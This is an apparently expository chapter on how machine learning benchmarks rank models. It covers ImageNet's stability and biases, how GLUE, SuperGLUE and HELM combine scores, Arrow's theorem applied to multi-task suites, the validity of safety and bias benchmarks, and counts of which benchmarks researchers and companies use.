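Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while rankings hold. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take σ = 1 and two models with skills of 2 and 1.5. On a test with a mean difficulty of 0.8, they score 80% and 69%. On a harder test with a mean of 1.3, they score 69% and 56%. Neither score would be a good guide to performance on the other test, but the better model wins both times, and it also loses less, as the later models did on the rebuilt tests.

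Wrong labels can be harmless for the same reason. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that is really 80% accurate will score about 72% and one that is 70% accurate about 63%, so their ranking stays the same. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that, when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models on a fixed budget is to label more examples once each. If so, ImageNet's elaborate voting was unnecessary for comparing models, provided that the labellers' mistakes did not favour one of them.

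The skill model rests on the strong assumption that one number can describe how good a program is on any set of pictures. If one program is better with dogs and another with furniture, the winner depends on how many dogs are in the test. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested how far the assumption holds by making a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. They chose 1,000 categories that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B, which contains about five billion captioned images from the web. A language model chose the pictures by comparing their captions with each category's definition, and nobody checked the results.

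They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, from AlexNet to recent ones, with the same budget for tuning each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The models ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the best was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on each. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that, for ranking models, there may be nothing special about ImageNet except its scale and diversity.

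This is impressive, but the nine designs were not a random sample. Salaudeen and Hardt chose them for their influence, which came largely from success on ImageNet. A design that did badly on ImageNet but would have done well on ImageNot would probably have been abandoned years ago, leaving it out of the comparison. The experiment shows that ImageNet's winners were not flukes, but it cannot show that the other designs deserved to be abandoned, which was the concern Bourlard and colleagues had raised about word error rate.

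### Pictures that nobody took for the web

ImageNot differs from ImageNet in many ways, but both consist of pictures people put on the internet. Doctors, farmers and biologists often work with other kinds of images. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57% to 83%, and trained them further on six practical tasks: identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, grading eye disease in diabetics, locating proteins in microscope images, detecting skin cancer, diagnosing diseased cassava leaves, and classifying land from satellite images.

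Early improvements on ImageNet generally helped on the other tasks, but those after VGG, a design from 2014, mostly did not. Among models with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of 0.29 points on the protein task and 0.11 on the animal task, but no more than 0.05 on each of the other four. The satellite task is weak evidence, because nearly every model scored above 98.5% and had little room to improve. Models had plenty of room to improve on the eye disease task. Fang and colleagues raised their scores on it with larger images, extra training data and more varied distortions of the training pictures, while ResNet-152 did slightly worse than the smaller ResNet-50. For cassava leaves, the winner of a public competition found that MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, was within 0.1 points of a much stronger ImageNet model.

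These results conflict with ImageNot less than they appear to. Simon Kornblith and other colleagues had earlier found that better ImageNet models brought consistent gains on twelve other datasets, but Fang and colleagues found that all twelve had come from the web. ImageNet rankings therefore seem reliable for web photographs and much less so for images from microscopes or clinics. Fang's group also compared only the stronger models, where differences are smaller and more easily reversed, while the ImageNot comparison included models as old as AlexNet.

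The practical tasks had something in common that ImageNet accuracy didn't measure. On every task except the satellite one, a model's average score on the other five helped predict its result even after Fang and colleagues controlled for its ImageNet accuracy. They suggest using the average over all six as a benchmark. If researchers had done this in 2014, they might have spent more effort on training data and less on new network designs.

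### Name that dataset

In 2011, a year before AlexNet, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros asked whether image datasets represented the visual world or only themselves. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) recounts their worry that researchers chasing the latest benchmark numbers had lost sight of the field's purpose. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, but if every dataset were a fair sample of the world, it would have done no better than chance, about 8%. They also found that a program trained to recognise cars in one dataset did much worse on the cars in another.

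Researchers responded over the next decade by building much larger and more varied datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. A modern network identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to look through the training pictures. When ImageNet replaced DataComp, the network's accuracy rose to 92.7%. As a control, Liu and He divided one dataset at random into three, and the network did no better than chance on new pictures.

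The network might have recognised something trivial, such as how each dataset's files were compressed. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. But they also found that a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers scored 72.4%, far more than the people did, which is suspicious for a task that is supposed to require understanding pictures.

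Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) suggest in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the clue was image size. Pictures are resized to a standard size before training, which leaves faint traces of their original dimensions, and these dimensions differ between datasets. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, one network assigned 808 of them to DataComp. Networks trained only on the traces of resizing identified the right dataset 88% to 89% of the time, more often than networks trained on the pictures. The two researchers also had a program sort the pictures into three groups by content, without telling it about the datasets, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

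Their conclusion that the datasets differ very little in content goes too far. A program that sorts pictures into natural groups will put beaches with beaches, and can miss that one dataset has more beaches than another. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reduced pictures to one kind of information at a time, such as the outlines of objects or a written description, and could still tell the datasets apart much better than chance. The datasets do differ in content, but the 84.7% greatly overstates the difference, so the game that Torralba and Efros invented to expose bad measurement has a construct validity problem too.

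Liu and He also repeated the cross-dataset test, using six datasets including ImageNet. Training on a dataset still gave the best results on that dataset. Training on a mixture of all six, with no more pictures in total, gave the best average result.

ImageNet is also biased by the way its creators filtered it. Workers chose pictures by looking at them, and probably preferred typical ones. Shirali and Hardt rebuilt the dataset in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* by choosing pictures from their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the rebuilt version, which supports an old suspicion that ImageNet's pictures are stereotypical and too simple.

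### Labels for people

Liu and He distinguish this kind of bias from social bias. A dataset of indoor furniture represents the world very badly but is mostly free of stereotypes about people. The full version of ImageNet did contain such stereotypes. Its 2,832 categories of people, copied from WordNet, included slurs and judgements of character that no photograph could support. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen made a website, ImageNet Roulette, that applied these categories to visitors' photographs of themselves, and it gave many visitors insulting labels.

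Kaiyu Yang, Fei-Fei Li, Olga Russakovsky and others from ImageNet's team had been reviewing the same categories. They judged 1,593 of them offensive or potentially offensive, and began removing them and about 600,000 pictures. They then asked workers how easily a picture could show each of the remaining 1,239. "Philanthropist", for example, is not something one can see. Only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. The team also counted the people in the pictures by apparent gender, skin colour and age, and found too few women, dark-skinned people and people over 40. They proposed a tool that would let users request a balanced selection.

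None of this changed the contest's data, since its three categories of people were not among the offensive ones. A researcher could have followed ImageNet scores for a decade without learning of the problem. But people also appear in many pictures from the contest's other categories. In 2021 the team found faces in 17% of the contest's pictures and released a version with the faces blurred. Training and testing on the blurred pictures lowered models' accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so the benchmark could protect people's privacy and remain almost as useful.

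The geographic imbalance in ImageNet's pictures has been harder to fix, and removing categories and blurring faces did not reduce it. In 2017 Shreya Shankar and colleagues at Google estimated, from the photographs whose location they could trace, that about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Google's Open Images dataset was similarly skewed, and a classifier trained on it recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. In 2018 Google held a contest in which entrants trained on Open Images and were scored on pictures from other parts of the world. The contest tested whether methods could cope with the imbalance but did not change the training data.

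### How much of the shift was ImageNet's doing

Russakovsky and colleagues credit the arrival of deep networks to the combination of large amounts of training data, efficient programs and graphics processors. The contest's results show that neither data nor graphics processors were enough alone. The runner-up in 2012 had the same 1.2 million training pictures as SuperVision but made about 60% more errors. In 2011, a University of Amsterdam team used a graphics processor to train a conventional classifier and won that year's small contest in locating objects, but the win didn't change anyone's mind about methods. Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, but AlexNet took five or six days to train on two graphics cards, and a network of its size would probably have memorised the training set if trained on the 20,000 or so pictures of PASCAL VOC.

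Deep networks were already succeeding without ImageNet. Speech researchers began switching to them in 2011 because of results on telephone calls, and in the same year Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used convolutional networks trained on graphics processors to win a contest in recognising traffic signs. Computer vision researchers would probably have adopted deep networks before long even without ImageNet. The ImageNot results suggest that the same designs would have done best on another dataset of the same size.

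But no such dataset existed in 2012. Researchers could easily dismiss the traffic sign result as a success on a narrow task, but a lead of ten points across 1,000 categories was harder to dismiss. ImageNet therefore probably brought the change forward by a few years, and its size mattered much more than the particular pictures in it.

Soon after 2012, researchers also found that a network trained on ImageNet could learn a different task from far fewer pictures than a new network would need. Liu and He doubt that the deep learning revolution would have happened if training on ImageNet had helped only with ImageNet's own task. The careful labelling did help with this kind of reuse. When Salaudeen and Hardt reused their trained networks on CIFAR-10, those trained on ImageNet did notably better than those trained on ImageNot, although the two datasets had ranked the designs in the same order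 when used as benchmarks.

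## GLUE and HELM: what happens when many tests become one ranking

By 2018 language researchers wanted a model that had learned enough English to help with almost any task, much as vision researchers could reuse networks trained on ImageNet. Most language programs did one job, such as sorting film reviews, and struggled with text from an unfamiliar source. A benchmark with one task did little to identify a more general model, because a specialised program could score just as well on it. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined nine existing datasets into a benchmark suite, a set of benchmarks published together, often with one combined score.

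### Nine tasks and one average

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, covers only English, and every question concerns one sentence or a pair.

| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 |
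| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same thing? | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| QQP | Are these two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 |
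| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Is this the right reading of the pronoun? | 634 | 146 |

Wang and colleagues deliberately included tasks with few training examples. A program that learned each task from scratch would do badly on those, so a high overall score should require knowledge carried over from other text.

The overall score is the plain average of the nine task scores, even though those scores are on different scales. The CoLA score is a correlation, so guessing gets about 0, while guessing on RTE, a choice between two answers, gets about 50%. Each task also counts equally regardless of its size, so one answer on the small WNLI test affects the overall score about as much as 2,700 answers about Quora questions.

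Scores rose quickly. An early system trained separately on each task, using other text only to learn how single words are typically used, scored 63.7. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. Both were first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, then adjusted to each task. By early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE appeared, the leading system had reached 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's successor, reports an estimate of 87.1 for people without special expertise.

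The suite had largely worked as its creators hoped. A method that raised scores on many tasks at once was clearly useful beyond a single task, and OpenAI and Google used GLUE to show this for GPT and BERT. The top system's overall lead over people meant much less, because it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks and was still nearly eight points behind on RTE.

WNLI shows how much one small task could affect the GLUE average. Because of a quirk in its training data, a program that memorised the examples could score below chance, so many teams just submitted the most common answer, which was right 65% of the time. Then researchers found a way to generate extra training data and reached 90.4%. Averaged over nine tasks, that gain adds about 2.8 points to the overall score, more than twice the margin by which the leading system beat people.

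GLUE also includes 1,100 diagnostic examples that do not count towards the average. One tests whether a system recognises that "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird". On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1, people averaged 0.80 and the best systems of 2019 about 0.42. On some kinds of sentence, including those that depend on the word "or", systems scored at or below chance.

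### Right answers from half a question

A model could get some MNLI questions right without reading the whole question. To build the dataset, its creators showed online workers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one that must be true if the first is true, one that might be, and one that cannot be. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", a worker might write "A person is playing an instrument", "A man is playing for charity" and "Nobody is on the stage". People who write hundreds of these fall into habits. Denying something is a quick way to contradict it, so words like "nobody" and "never" become a sign of contradiction. Replacing "guitar" with the vaguer "instrument" is a safe way to write a sentence that must be true.

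In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested how much these habits revealed the answers. They trained a simple classifier on the second sentence of each pair alone. A program given only "Nobody is on the stage" cannot work out whether it contradicts the missing sentence. But the classifier was right about 53% of the time on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, an older dataset made in the same way, compared with about a third for guessing. The researchers then retested more sophisticated models on just the questions the classifier got wrong. The models' accuracy fell considerably, which suggests that they had been using some of the same clues.

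GLUE's creators knew about this problem and repeated the experiment on their diagnostic examples. Classifiers trained on the second sentences of SNLI and MNLI got 32.7% and 36.4% of them right, close to chance, so the diagnostic set was free of these particular clues. MNLI still had its clues and stayed in the average. An early version of QNLI had a different flaw that let systems solve an easier problem than the intended one, and the team replaced it. Nobody could have found either flaw from the overall score, because it counts correct answers the same whether they come from a shortcut or from understanding the sentence.

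### SuperGLUE lasts twenty months

For SuperGLUE, much the same group asked other researchers to suggest harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the suitable ones on BERT and on people, and dropped any that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. They ended up with eight tasks, two of them versions of GLUE's hardest. In one of the new tasks, a model has to choose the likelier cause of an event, such as whether "my body cast a shadow over the grass" because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass.

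The group again weighted every task equally, saying they had no "fair criterion" for doing otherwise. People averaged 89.8, and the group's best system averaged 71.5. The group limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month to stop teams from learning the hidden answers through repeated attempts.

On 5 January 2021, less than two years after SuperGLUE appeared, a Google system scored 90.2 on it. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 a day later, as Endicott reported in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. Microsoft's researchers wrote that their model had "by no means" reached human-level language understanding. Samuel Bowman, one of the suite's creators, said in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect much further progress. He did not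 expect a successor soon.

The human average was also a strange target, because people did much better on some tasks than on others. They scored 100% on pronouns but only 80% on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A system could do worse than people on pronouns and still beat their average by doing better on word meanings.

### HELM's grid

By 2022 language models could attempt a new task from written instructions, without retraining, but developers tested them on different tasks. That year Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. They chose 16 core scenarios, such as summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage, and found that earlier models had results for an average of only 17.9% of them. Some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang's team ran 30 models on the same scenarios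 under the same conditions, which raised the average to 96%.

HELM's results form a grid, with scenarios down one side and seven metrics along the other. The metrics are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team filled only 87.5% of the grid because some metrics don't apply to some scenarios. Readers can see, for example, whether an accurate model is slow or does worse when words are misspelled.

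Even within one metric, the scenarios use different scales. A good score for summaries may be a poor one for multiple-choice questions, so an average score would mean little. HELM uses the mean win rate instead, which avoids having to decide how many points of summarising are worth one point of question answering. A model's win rate in a scenario is the share of the other models it beats, and the mean win rate is the average of these shares over the scenarios.

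### Two losing models change the winner

The mean win rate has a flaw of its own. Suppose a suite has three tasks, and model A beats model B on tasks 1 and 2 but loses on task 3. If these are the only two models compared, A leads with a win rate of 2/3.

Two more models, C and D, now join the comparison. Both rank below A and B on tasks 1 and 2. On task 3, they rank below B but above A.

| Model | Opponents beaten on task 1 | Opponents beaten on task 2 | Opponents beaten on task 3 | Win rate |
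|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6/9 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 7/9 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4/9 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/9 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. A and B each gain two wins from the newcomers on tasks 1 and 2, but on task 3 B gains two and A gains none.

Counting the models that scored between B and A on task 3 is a poor way to measure the size of A's defeat, so it is a weak defense of the new ranking. C and D might be two versions of the same program, and all four scores might lie within half a point of each other. B's developer could even take first place by releasing a few weaker models that, like C and D, fall between B and A on that task.

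Evaluators still use win rates. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the strength of 117 models by pooling their wins across 158 benchmarks. It took the scores from developers' own reports, so a model's opponents on each benchmark depend on which other developers published a result. Each of the 56 models with a result on Humanity's Last Exam gets 55 comparisons from that benchmark, while each of the four with a result on HumanEval gets only three.

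The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting rules cannot entirely avoid this sort of problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied Arrow's theorem to suites by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Take any rule that turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking, with at least three tasks and three models. One would like it to meet four conditions:

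- No single task decides the overall order by itself.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also finishes above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

No rule can meet all four. The mean win rate meets the others but fails the third, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

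The obvious fix of ranking one model above another whenever it wins on more tasks, regardless of the other models, can fail to produce an overall ranking. One of Zhang and Hardt's examples has three models and nine tasks. The first model beats the second on six tasks, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five. Each model loses to another, so the rule can't put any of them first.

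### More diversity, less stability

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use the order of the models and ignore the size of their scores. It doesn't apply to GLUE's average, because adding a model cannot change another model's average. Averages still have a problem, because a point may be much easier to gain on one task than on another.

Suppose a suite has two tasks with yes-or-no questions. Model X scores 90% and 70%, and model Y scores 86% and 76%, so Y has the higher average, 81 to 80. Now someone replaces half of the second task's labels with coin flips. Both models' scores on that task move halfway towards 50%, to 60% and 63%. X is still better at the first task and Y at the second, but X now has the higher average, 75 to 74.5. Random wrong labels leave the ranking unchanged on a single test such as ImageNet, but in a suite they reduce the affected task's weight in the average.

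Zhang and Hardt used this to measure how fragile a ranking is. For suites that average their scores, they searched for the mixture of label noise that would disturb the ranking most. For suites that use win rates, they took the top fifth of models and searched for the most disruptive set of weaker models to add. They recorded the share of model pairs whose order changed and the furthest any model moved in the ranking.

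They compared this fragility with a suite's diversity, by which they meant disagreement between its tasks about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the tasks and the average total. If the ranking is the same on every task, some models get only high ranks and others only low ones, so S is as large as possible and the diversity is 0. If the rankings are random, the totals are nearly equal and the diversity is close to 1. In the example with A, B, C and D, the totals are 6, 5, 8 and 11, so S is 21 and the diversity is 0.53.

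Three of the seven suites that average their scores show the range of results:

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs that changed order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | about 9 places, among 28 models |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | about 62 places, among 87 models |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | about 85 places, among 100 models |

The Open LLM Leaderboard combined six tasks, including mathematics problems, science questions and tests of common sense. When half of all pairs change order, a ranking is no closer to the original than a random order would be. Across all the suites that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of changed pairs was 0.96. It was lower, at 0.61, for the eleven suites that use win rates, including three parts of HELM, possibly because some of their results were missing and Zhang and Hardt had to estimate them. In more than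 half of these eleven suites, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more.

The direction of this result is almost inevitable, because if every task ranks the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change the overall order. A suite made of one task copied a hundred times, for example, is perfectly stable. The sizes of the effects are more informative, but they describe the worst case, since the search could randomise about 99% of a task's labels, which practically removes it from the suite. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of every task's labels intact, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order instead of 54%, though one model still moved about 45 places.

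Diversity in this sense can also come from messy data. Almost anyone could enter a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while GLUE and SuperGLUE had stricter rules. Zhang and Hardt suspect that odd entries caused some of the disagreement. As a check, they divided ImageNet's categories at random into 20 groups and treated each group as a task. The resulting ranking was the most stable of any real benchmark they tested, as expected if the groups all measure the same thing.

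### Choosing the tasks can choose the winner

Removing a task is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues demonstrated their "benchmark lottery" partly by ranking the same methods on different selections of tasks from popular suites.

In SuperGLUE's first published results, the ranking of two of the simplest systems depends on a single task. One system ignored the questions and always gave the most common answer, and it scored 47.1. The other represented a text by its words without regard to their order, and it scored 44.3. Without MultiRC, a reading test in which a system marks each suggested answer true or false, the second system leads by 50.8 to 49.4.

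MultiRC's scoring explains most of this. One of its two metrics, F1, gives no credit for correctly rejecting a false answer. A program that marks every answer true can therefore score about 61%, while one that marks every answer false scores zero. Nobody would use either program, but the same scoring also applies to strong models that are only a point or two apart.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

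Anyone who groups a suite's tasks under headings such as "reasoning" or "bias" assumes that the tests under each heading measure roughly the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this assumption in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks cover capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover safety, for example whether a model refuses harmful requests. The team left out four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on formatting details.

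They borrowed two requirements from psychology. Two tests of the same concept should rank the models similarly, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else. The capability benchmarks generally met the first requirement but not the second. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests, and only summarising was distinct from the other capabilities. Many safety benchmarks failed the first requirement. For bias, refusal, and recognising unsafe content, the correlations between tests of the same concept were often near zero or negative.

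Desai and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be many kinds of bias that have little to do with one another, in which case two good tests could disagree. Their labels were also broad, because benchmark creators often say only vaguely what they are measuring. Capability tests may agree because a general ability helps with everything, but this analysis did not separate out that ability. Still, a reader who sees one number labelled "bias" would not suspect that another reasonable test might have ranked the models quite differently.

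How a test was scored often mattered more to its rankings than its subject did. Tests that used a language model to mark answers tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were supposed to measure. In a statistical model with three scoring formats, sharing a format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Similarly, a benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to another benchmark's results for gender bias.

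BBQ, a popular test of bias, shows how a test can be put in the wrong category. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing missing information. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Averaging BBQ accuracy with a reasoning score may therefore count much of the same ability twice. This is a particular problem because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

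In a second bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and scores worse if its predictions differ between groups. Models that did well on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this test. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned more about real inequalities in income, and that this affects their answers.

### The same preparation for every model

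Some disagreement between tests may come from how the models were trained. If one developer includes thousands of school mathematics problems in the training data and another includes none, a mathematics test partly measures that difference. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call including such problems "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating. It differs from contamination because the model has practised the kind of question on the test without seeing the actual questions.

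In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried Hardt's remedy of equal preparation on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, seven of them from GLUE. For each benchmark, they trained a copy of each model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples, then tested that copy.

The rankings became much more alike. Before the extra training, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average. Afterwards, they did so about 88% of the time, halving the disagreement. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from about 78% of model pairs to 92%.

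*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the method that needs no training examples, which is useful because many newer benchmarks have none. This version also brought the rankings on the two mathematics tests closer together.

The common training might have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the original models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this ranking closely matched the later benchmark rankings, which is good evidence that the common training revealed differences that already existed. The match was much weaker for models that had been trained to follow instructions.

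The high final agreement still calls for caution, partly because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion adjustable numbers, and larger models usually do better at everything. This range probably helps explain why the final agreement was so high, but it cannot explain the improvement, because rankings of the same models agreed less before the training. Two large models of similar quality might still change places from one test to the next. The extra training could also teach every model the same shortcuts, because MNLI's training examples contain the clues that Gururangan and colleagues found.

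The method also differs from an ordinary benchmark because it compares models after further training. That helps someone choosing a model to train for a hospital or a law firm, but not someone who wants to use a chatbot as it is. The test is also hard to apply to some companies' models, because those companies make it difficult for outsiders to retrain them.

### When a single ranking is worth having

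For general ability, a combined ranking is less arbitrary than Arrow's theorem might suggest. The theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible pattern of disagreement, but capability tests agree on most pairs of models when the models differ widely. Most of the trouble comes with models that are nearly equal, which is unfortunate because most people want a leaderboard to tell them the order of the top few. Desai and colleagues found fairly consistent capability rankings among models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Zhang and Hardt found very inconsistent rankings among the top 100 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which were probably much closer in ability.

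If capability tests agree this well, a suite adds less information than its number of tests suggests, and Zhang and colleagues argue that fewer benchmarks would be enough if models were prepared equally. The extra tests are most useful for finding exceptions. In July 2019, the leading system on GLUE was still well behind people on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a gap hidden by its average score. Someone choosing a system for that task would have needed the RTE score rather than the overall ranking.

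Averaging is worst when improving on one test tends to lower the score on another. Some safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others whether it answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, and a model that refuses nothing would score the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the average can't distinguish a useless model from a dangerous one. Publishing two rankings is better in such cases, much as some interpretability benchmarks have separate tracks for different goals.

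## Which benchmarks researchers use: two counts and the dispute over monoculture

The people who made GLUE and HELM chose the tests in their suites, but they couldn't control which tests everyone else ran. Two groups of researchers have counted which ones people use, and their results seem to conflict. One found that most research communities concentrated on a few datasets in papers from 2015 to 2020. The other looked at company announcements from 2025 and found that most benchmarks each appeared in only one company's announcements.

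### Crowding in research papers

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website that listed machine learning papers and the datasets they used. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, and measured how unevenly the papers in each group were distributed across the available datasets. The count covers 26,691 papers, 133 tasks and 2,063 datasets.

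Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Applied to datasets, it is

Gini = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

Suppose 20 papers each use one of four datasets. If each dataset is used by five papers, all the differences are zero and so is the Gini. If the datasets are used by 12, 5, 2 and 1 papers, the six possible pairs differ by 7, 10, 11, 3, 4 and 1, which averages 6. The Gini is this average difference divided by twice the average use, which is 5, so it is 6/10, or 0.6. If all 20 papers used one dataset, the Gini would be 1.

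By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60, as uneven as a split of 12, 5, 2 and 1. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, a rise of 0.1 is the change from 10, 6, 3 and 1 to 12, 5, 2 and 1, which is noticeable but modest. The website covered recent papers better than old ones, which might have distorted the trend. But the papers it included received at least 86% of the citations in every year, and a second measure of evenness gave the same result.

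Communities also borrowed many of the datasets they used. In the median task, 57.8% of dataset use involved data that researchers had created for another task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language research. Most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but they used the borrowed ones more. Only about 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Some borrowers added new labels to suit their own task and others used the data unchanged, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

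More than half of all use went to datasets from twelve institutions. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its last author, so one famous dataset can greatly raise a university's share. In a check on a larger and messier sample, nine institutions accounted for half of all use. Princeton came first, probably because Fei-Fei Li worked there when she released ImageNet. Microsoft, AT&T and Google were also among the nine.

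Koch and colleagues suspect that such institutions steer the field's agenda, though they did not test this. The worry is more concrete in face recognition, where companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight main datasets. Researchers also crowd onto a few benchmarks for innocent reasons. A community has to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is good, and few institutions can collect medical records or self-driving car logs.

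### Scatter in company announcements

Baack and colleagues examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and counted 231 benchmarks that the developers highlighted. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. About 17 appeared in the announcements of six or more developers. The most popular was AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

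Some of this variation is harmless, because the catalogue includes models that produce pictures, sound or video, and there is no need to compare a speech generator with a programming assistant. But companies also use announcements to advertise their models, which gives them a reason to leave out poor results. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks and each comes first on ten. If each developer announces only its wins, the two announcements will have no benchmark in common and both models will look unbeaten. Baack and colleagues could see only what the companies published, so they could not tell how many results were left out.

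The way companies present benchmarks gives other reasons for suspicion. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under "reasoning" or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases. Developers also reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, more than half of which dated from 2025. Companies can be selective about models as well as tests. Some privately tried several versions on a popular leaderboard before publishing one.

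None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or safety. Developers usually put such results in longer technical documents, which Baack and colleagues left out of their count, so companies may measure bias and safety without advertising the results.

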